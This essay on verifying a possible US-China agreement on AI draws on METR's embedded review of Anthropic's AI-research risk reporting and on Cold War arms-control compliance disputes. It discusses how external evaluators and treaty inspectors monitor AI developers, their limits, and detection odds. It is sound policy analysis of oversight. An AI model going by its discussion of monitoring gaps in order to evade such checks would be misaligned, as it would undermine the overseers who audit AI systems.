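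Amodo cites the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment as an inspiration but does not mention a Chinese partner. A Chinese red team would have good reason to look for weaknesses that a Western one might miss, such as a hidden way for the device to send data to its maker. If Chinese experts see the equipment only after it is finished, they may have to build their own.

### What METR could see inside Anthropic

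To learn what a company intends to do with a model, inspectors need its records and access to its staff, because a current sensor cannot show this. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 are a useful test of how much a company will show inspectors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which METR lists measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for training in each domain, test scores for internal models, and interviews with staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or get direct access to the unreleased models.

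The access let METR question the company's public account. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

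METR's more important disagreement with Anthropic was about an early warning threshold the company had set itself for risks from AI that does AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. An outsider who had read only the public report would have had much less basis for questioning Anthropic's judgement.

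Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, but METR had the right to disclose that material was missing and to say whether its findings depended on it. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, although they still have to rely on METR's judgement. A treaty should include the same disclosure rule.

An agreement between governments would have to settle whether each government sees the inspectors' evidence or only their conclusions. New START inspectors reported directly to their own governments, which could weigh the evidence themselves. A neutral inspectorate might instead see everything, as METR saw a great deal, and tell Beijing only that an American company had complied. Beijing would then have to trust the inspectors, as the public now has to trust METR. This would protect the company better, but it would do little to reassure a government that suspected the inspectors of favouring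 the Americans.

The redactions also covered the kind of information that compute accounting needs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive. Bot Mutiny, a little-known news site, reports in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) that midway through the assessment Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. If this is right, METR did not complete the check most like an inspection of declared computing. Anthropic has said it plans to let outside evaluators monitor its compute figures, so it does not seem to object to such checks in principle.

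Anthropic has since loosened its terms. For an earlier METR review, published on 20 October, Anthropic had the right to veto publication, and the reviewers saw only its internal risk report. Anthropic made no redactions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Under the arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR staff get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports.

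Amodei has described embedded evaluators as "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" and compared them with supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this and answers "No". He argues that METR is not independent enough and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those people. The reviewers have been willing to contradict Anthropic in public, which is some evidence against the harshest version of this criticism.

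The criticism would be much harder to answer if it came from China, since METR is an American group working at an American company's invitation. Treaty inspectors would need a right of entry that the company could not withdraw, and they would have to come from countries that both sides accept. There would also need to be more of them, since METR's team at one company amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny.

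Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are discussing how to verify and audit AI companies before the companies have made claims clear enough to check. This is a serious problem for promises to develop AI safely, but less of a problem for a promise to declare runs above 10²⁶ operations, because that promise sets a numerical threshold.

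Inspectors would also have to protect what they learned. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and systematically probed its systems in May. In one attempt, they tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An international inspectorate that held details of both countries' largest training runs would attract much more capable attackers, probably including both countries' intelligence services.

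### Why the same tools do little for weapons

Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI weapons as verifiable only to a "very limited" degree today, and to a "limited" degree even after five years of serious effort. They consider data centres much easier to check because they stay in one place and a large training run lasts for weeks, which gives inspectors time to install a sensor and come back to read it. A drone, by contrast, carries a small chip, moves around, and may choose a target in less than a second.

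The tools also cannot show whether a person approved the drone's target. A current sensor on the drone's chip might show only that its software was running when the weapon fired. Inspectors could test the software in a trusted facility, but the army that owned it could change it afterwards. The army would also have to hand over code for the test, which an enemy might use to learn how to deceive the weapon.

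A sealed recorder on each drone could store the operator's approvals. But armed forces would worry that it might also reveal where the drone had been, and many recorders would not survive the attack. Even a perfect recorder could not show whether the operator had studied the target or approved every attack without checking.

Neither government would let its rival connect a monitoring device to the computers that control its nuclear weapons, because the device could reveal how ready the forces were or give an attacker a way in. Installing one might still be physically possible, since nuclear command systems are few and much of their equipment stays in one place.

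If an agreement covered military data centres, the checks could still detect a very large training run there, but much weapons software probably needs far less computing. Inspectors who found a large run would learn its size, but not whether the finished model would advise a commander or choose targets itself.

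## Judging compliance and answering a breach

Suppose sensors at a Chinese data centre detect what looks like a large training run that China has not declared, and Beijing replies that the chips were forecasting the weather. American analysts put the chance of a secret training run at 70%. The president then has to judge whether 70% is enough to accuse China of a breach, which sensor data cannot determine. Governments make a similar judgment before they sign an agreement, when they ask whether they would detect cheating often enough and soon enough.

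### How much doubt is acceptable

American officials have traditionally asked whether verification is "adequate". In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), Sidney Graybeal, who had handled complaints about the SALT I agreements for the United States, told senators that deciding this "involves a judgment". He explained that someone who believes a small nuclear force is enough to deter an attack may not worry much about monitoring every provision, while someone who doubts that American forces are strong enough probably will.

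The physicist Allan Krass offered a more definite standard in a 1985 book for SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm. He argued that verification is adequate if it detects militarily significant violations in time for an appropriate response. Governments can still disagree about which violations are significant. Krass noted that the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations all reported good compliance with SALT, but that the Reagan administration then rejected the agreements on the same evidence. Reagan's officials held a different military doctrine, in which even a small advantage could matter.

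Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* covers the nuclear test ban talks from Eisenhower's presidency to Clinton's. Daley draws on it to argue that technical evidence narrows such disagreements without settling them, and that some politicians exploit the remaining doubt. For example, it was physically possible to muffle a nuclear test in a large cavity, so opponents of a ban assumed that a cheater would do it well. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity secretly.

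*The politics of verification* (1993), a journal article with the same title as Gallagher's book, is harsher. It argues that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in seismic monitoring and then called them a fatal flaw, when the main obstacle was that several American administrations were unwilling to agree to a ban. The argument has some merit, because an official who wanted to keep testing bombs would have found it easier to say that the Soviets might cheat than to argue openly for testing.

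The same kind of argument will probably arise over AI. An official who thinks a secret training run would give China a three-month lead might accept a fairly large chance of failing to detect it. One who thinks the first country to automate AI research will stay ahead permanently would find almost no verification adequate.

### Three inspections a year or seven

The best-known dispute over adequacy concerned underground nuclear tests. In August 1960 the United States suggested 20 inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. Moscow withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in spies.

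A misunderstanding then made things worse. In late 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean twice met a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history of the talks, recounts that the Soviets apparently believed afterwards that the United States would accept two to four inspections. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept the lower figure, and Kennedy replied that nobody had offered it. The United States reduced its demand to seven in February 1963, but the Soviets would not accept more than three.

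The value of four more inspections depended on how many tremors remained unexplained. Suppose instruments leave 100 unexplained tremors a year and one of them is a secret test. If inspectors choose at random, three inspections have a 3% chance of finding it and seven have a 7% chance. If better instruments or other intelligence cut the list to 10, the chances rise to 30% and 70%. If only three remain, three inspections are enough to check them all. The American estimates of 1959 had greatly exaggerated the number of suspicious earthquakes, so the Soviet offer may have been much better than it seemed.

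Neither leader had much room to compromise. Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, while Khrushchev had said that more than three inspections would amount to spying. According to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev said on 2 July 1963 that a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water was feasible because it would avoid the inspection issue. When the final talks opened two weeks later, he refused all inspections, and the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The United States and the Soviet Union later carried out more than a thousand underground tests.

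Washington and Beijing could make a similar compromise on AI. If they could not agree on site visits, they could limit the agreement to data centres big enough to find by satellite. Small sites would then be exempt, as underground tests were after 1963, and developers would have a reason to move their work there.

### The odds of catching a cheat

Suppose an AI agreement covers 50 data centres in each country, and one government is secretly training a model at 2 of its own. Inspectors visit 18 randomly chosen sites in that country a year, as many as New START allowed. The chance that they miss both offending sites is 32/50 × 31/49, or about 40%, so they have about a 60% chance of visiting at least one. If inspectors notice the breach on only 80% of visits to an offending site, the chance of detection falls to about 50%.

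A 50% chance of exposure might be enough to deter one government and not another. In the earlier example of two states deciding whether to field a weapon, cheating gained 5 and honesty 3, so the expected penalty had to be at least 2. A government that would lose 5 if exposed, because it depends on foreign trade and allies, faces an expected penalty of 2.5 and should comply. A government already under heavy sanctions might lose only 3, which makes its expected penalty 1.5, so it cheats. If a third government thinks a secret model would be worth 10, it would have to lose at least 14 if exposed to be deterred.

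Graybeal pointed out that cheating has drawbacks even for a state that never gets caught. A secret weapons programme may take longer and cost more, and a weapon that engineers cannot test properly is less reliable. He also thought that Soviet uncertainty about what American intelligence could see was one of the best deterrents. This is a good reason to keep some monitoring methods secret, although secrecy makes it harder to convince the public that an agreement is verifiable.

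The 50% figure also assumes that the breach lasts all year. If it lasted three years and inspectors chose sites afresh each year, the chance of detection would rise to about 87%. But a training run may last only 100 days. Inspectors would make about five of their 18 annual visits in that time, and would have only about a 15% chance of detecting the run. They would need 66 visits a year to raise that chance to 50%, which is one reason to install sensors that work between visits.

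Inspectors will also raise false alarms. Suppose 5% of visits to compliant sites produce a suspicious result. A country that complies fully and receives 18 visits a year would have a 60% chance of at least one such result that year. If governments treated every suspicious result as a breach, they would accuse each other in most years, so they need a forum where they can ask questions first.

### The commission that met in private

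The United States and the Soviet Union took questions about compliance to the Standing Consultative Commission. Each side appointed a commissioner, and the two met privately in Geneva at least twice a year. Graybeal, the American commissioner from 1973 to 1976, thought the privacy let officials clear up a puzzling observation before anyone outside declared a violation.

American intelligence agencies reported what they had seen, a group of officials from several departments studied it, and the president decided whether to raise it. Instructions held by the Ford Library directed the commissioner to say that the United States was not accusing Moscow of a violation and wanted to resolve questions and, where necessary, get something corrected.

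By 1979 the United States had raised eight questions about Soviet compliance. In 1973 and 1974 it had seen signs that a Soviet air defence radar was tracking long-range missiles in flight, a possible step towards a banned missile defence. The Soviets denied breaking the treaty, but the activity stopped shortly after the Americans complained. Moscow raised questions too, and the Americans made the shelters over their Minuteman silos smaller in 1977, then removed them in May 1979.

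The most useful precedent for AI may be a breach that Moscow admitted. By early 1976 the Soviet navy was putting new missile submarines into service, and under the rules Moscow had to dismantle 51 older launchers in exchange. It was late with 41 of them. Soviet officials acknowledged this before the Americans raised it and promised to finish by 1 June. They also accepted an American demand that no more of the submarines begin sea trials until the work was done. The penalty was small, involved the same weapons as the breach, and ended once the overdue launchers were dismantled.

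Privacy also prevented some embarrassment. In 1975 American analysts investigated whether the Soviet Union had blinded US satellites with something like a laser. They concluded that the satellites had detected large fires along broken gas pipelines. The US government never raised the matter with the Soviet government, but the American press reported it as a Soviet violation.

The commission could not make up for gaps in an agreement. SALT I banned converting silos for light missiles into silos for "heavy" ones, but Moscow would not agree on a definition of "heavy", so the American delegation issued its own on the last day of the negotiations. When the Soviets deployed the SS-19, which was too large by the American definition, Washington could complain but could not call it a violation. Graybeal concluded that unilateral statements do not bind the other side. Bessent's account of what Trump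 and Xi agreed on military AI in Shenzhen is also a unilateral statement, so an American complaint based on it would probably fail in the same way.

Critics thought the commission too forgiving. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary under Reagan, called it "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities" when the problem was violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. He argued that the Carter administration had settled its concerns by accepting what the Soviets had done. His complaint is too sweeping, since the Soviets did stop or correct several of the activities, but he was right that the commission could do little when a government deliberately broke a rule and denied it.

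### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 an American satellite detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Cloud and long northern nights had helped hide it from satellites for several years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, so that neither side could use them to direct a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory.

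Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space. American officials did not believe this but could not agree on how to respond. The Pentagon wanted "offsetting violations", the arms control agency wanted old charges settled before any new agreement, and the State Department wanted clearer wording in future treaties. In 1988, five years after the discovery, a Pentagon-led study of "appropriate and proportionate responses" was still unfinished, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

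Soviet officials knew they had a weak case. In an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, the official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty. Construction stopped in October 1987. The following summer Moscow offered to dismantle the radar if Washington promised to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported. Washington insisted that the radar be dismantled before the two countries concluded a treaty on long-range weapons, but its officials were willing to help Moscow save face. The State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* suggests letting the Soviets salvage part of their investment and issuing a joint statement in support of the ABM Treaty.

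In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. On 23 October his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989), he implied that the armed forces had misled the country's leaders, who had needed time to learn the truth. Katayev's note, from nearly three years earlier, suggests that this was not the whole explanation. Demolition began around May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

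Washington got what it wanted, but it could wait safely because the radar was never finished and nobody could move or copy it. Moscow also wanted the new treaty, which the Americans could withhold. Gorbachev's wider reforms probably mattered at least as much as American pressure.

### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty's ban on ground-launched missiles, which began at a range of 500 kilometres, had an exception for tests. A state could fly a missile farther than that from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia used this exception to disguise a new cruise missile, the 9M729, according to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*. It first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired it from a mobile launcher over less than 500 kilometres. Each test looked legal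 until analysts realised that both involved the same missile.

The Arms Control Association reported that American officials believe Russia's missile tests began in 2008 and that they first raised them with Moscow in May 2013. The United States publicly declared a violation in July 2014. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* noted that this had taken about six years, and suggested that analysts may have disagreed about the missile or that Russia may not have flown it far enough to break the treaty until 2012 or 2013. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so American officials could not ask to visit a base.

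The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes what followed. The treaty's commission met in November 2016 and December 2017 without progress, and in the meantime Russia had begun to deploy the 9M729 missile. Russia denied the missile existed until the United States published its designation in late 2017, and then said it could not fly 500 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia offered to display the missile if the United States would show that its missile defence launchers in Romania could not fire banned missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the 9M729. It gave six months' notice of withdrawal on 2 February, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

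Withdrawal was a weak punishment. American intelligence officials thought Russia probably wanted to be free of the treaty while the United States stayed bound by it. Withdrawal ended that advantage, but it also let Russia build as many of the banned missiles as it liked. The United States had tried milder measures, including economic penalties and research on a missile of its own, but only began them in late 2017, when Russia's 9M729 missile was already in service.

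| Case | First suspicion | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late dismantling of Soviet launchers | Early 1976 | Moscow admitted the delay and finished the work by June | A few months |
| Air defence radar tracking missiles | 1973 | The activity stopped soon after an American complaint in early 1975 | About two years |
| Unexplained Soviet silos | 1973 | Washington accepted in early 1977 that they were control posts | About four years |
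| Krasnoyarsk radar | July 1983 | Moscow admitted the breach in October 1989 and began demolition by May 1990 | Six years to the admission, nearly seven to demolition |
| 9M729 missile | 2008 | The treaty ended in August 2019 | About eleven years |

### Catching a breach during training

A 100-day training run could start and finish between two regular sessions of the Standing Consultative Commission. Daley argues that a system that detects a banned run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He wants monitoring during training, a fast way to challenge a suspicious run, and consequences that escalate in steps.

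A fast procedure could work for a 100-day training run on 29,000 chips. Suppose sensors flag the run on day 10 and the accused government has three days to explain it. If the explanation fails, inspectors get in within five days, about as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for a challenge inspection. They spend a week checking samples of the work and report on day 25, with three-quarters of the run left. But on 290,000 chips the same run would take only 10 days, and the developer would finish before the accused government had replied.

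The two sides could agree that a flagged training run must pause until inspectors have reported. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, pausing 29,000 chips for 15 days would cost about $21 million. That is a lot for a false alarm, and a government could make accusations just to slow down a rival's best company. The agreement could limit each side to a few demands for a pause each year and make it pay for any that prove groundless. Inspectors would also have to watch other large sites during the pause, because the developer could continue training a saved copy of the model elsewhere.

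Someone must also decide whether the inspectors have found a breach. Scher and colleagues propose an executive council with only the United States and China as its first members, but the accused could then presumably block any finding against itself. It seems more realistic for a joint technical body to report the facts and how sure it is of them, and for each government to judge for itself. The United States divided the roles in much the same way over the 9M729, when policy officials, not the intelligence agencies, made the finding.

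### Four ways to respond

A government that waits for a grave breach before deciding how to respond may spend years in internal debate, as Washington did over Krasnoyarsk. Agreeing on a scale of responses in advance would be better.

| Response | Breach it would suit | How fast it could work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | A late declaration, or a run slightly above the threshold | Days | A cheat can use the talks to finish training |
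| Extra inspections | An unexplained run, or chips missing from a list | About a week | They reveal more secrets, and the host may refuse |
| Suspension of reciprocal benefits | A confirmed secret run, or a refusal to admit inspectors | Days, if officials have prepared it | Each side needs something the other would miss |
| Withdrawal | Repeated secret runs that nothing else has stopped | Six months under the INF Treaty's rules | It frees the cheat and usually ends the monitoring too |

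Suspension is the most promising response to a serious breach, because it hurts but can be reversed. Washington could suspend the licences that let a Chinese company rent advanced chips abroad, if it had granted them as part of the agreement. China would need a comparable measure. It could stop sending its own declarations, but this would leave both sides knowing less, as happened when Russia suspended New START. It could also restrict exports of rare earth metals, as it did in 2025, although that would extend a dispute about one data centre to the whole trade relationship.

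Punishment may also fail to undo the breach, as the Syrian and Novichok cases showed. An AI agreement could at least let the injured side start a training run of the same size immediately, without waiting six months to withdraw. This would remove much of the cheat's advantage, but it would also mean a second run that neither side had wanted.

Scher and colleagues would go further, with sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt the development of superintelligence. Such threats might work against a small country that both the United States and China wanted to stop. If the two used them against each other, disruption could mean sabotaging a nuclear power's data centres, which could easily be more dangerous than the training run it was meant to stop.

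### Who would make companies comply

The two governments would sign the agreement, but private companies would carry out most of the training runs, so a company might break the rules without its government's knowledge. It would be sensible to treat this as a breach by the state only if the government failed to stop the run within a fixed time, perhaps a week after learning of it. Moscow similarly had time to put things right in the 1976 case over its launchers before the Americans treated the delay as bad faith.

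In the United States, the Commerce Department is the most likely enforcer. Its Bureau of Industry and Security licenses chip exports and already collects chemical companies' declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The bureau has no general power to halt a training run inside the country, and the tests that CAISI runs are voluntary. Congress would probably have to pass a law granting that power, as it did for chemical inspections in 1998. Biden's 2023 reporting rule relied on the Defense Production Act, but requiring a report is a much smaller step than ordering a company to stop training.

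A company could also go to court, and the case might well outlast the training run. The law would therefore need to let officials order a pause first and let the company challenge it afterwards. American companies would dislike this, and their objection would be reasonable if the order rested on a false alarm.

China's closest counterpart is the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees the telecommunications and computing industries and handles the country's duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Cyberspace Administration's approval would not be enough, because a company would not need it for a model kept for internal use. Beijing could probably stop a company faster than Washington could, but American officials would have less confidence in the result because no independent court or press could reveal a sham order.

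Neither ministry could give orders to the armed forces. A suspicious run in a military data centre would be a matter for the Pentagon or China's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. In both countries, only the president could realistically order a halt, so officials would need a way to warn him within days.
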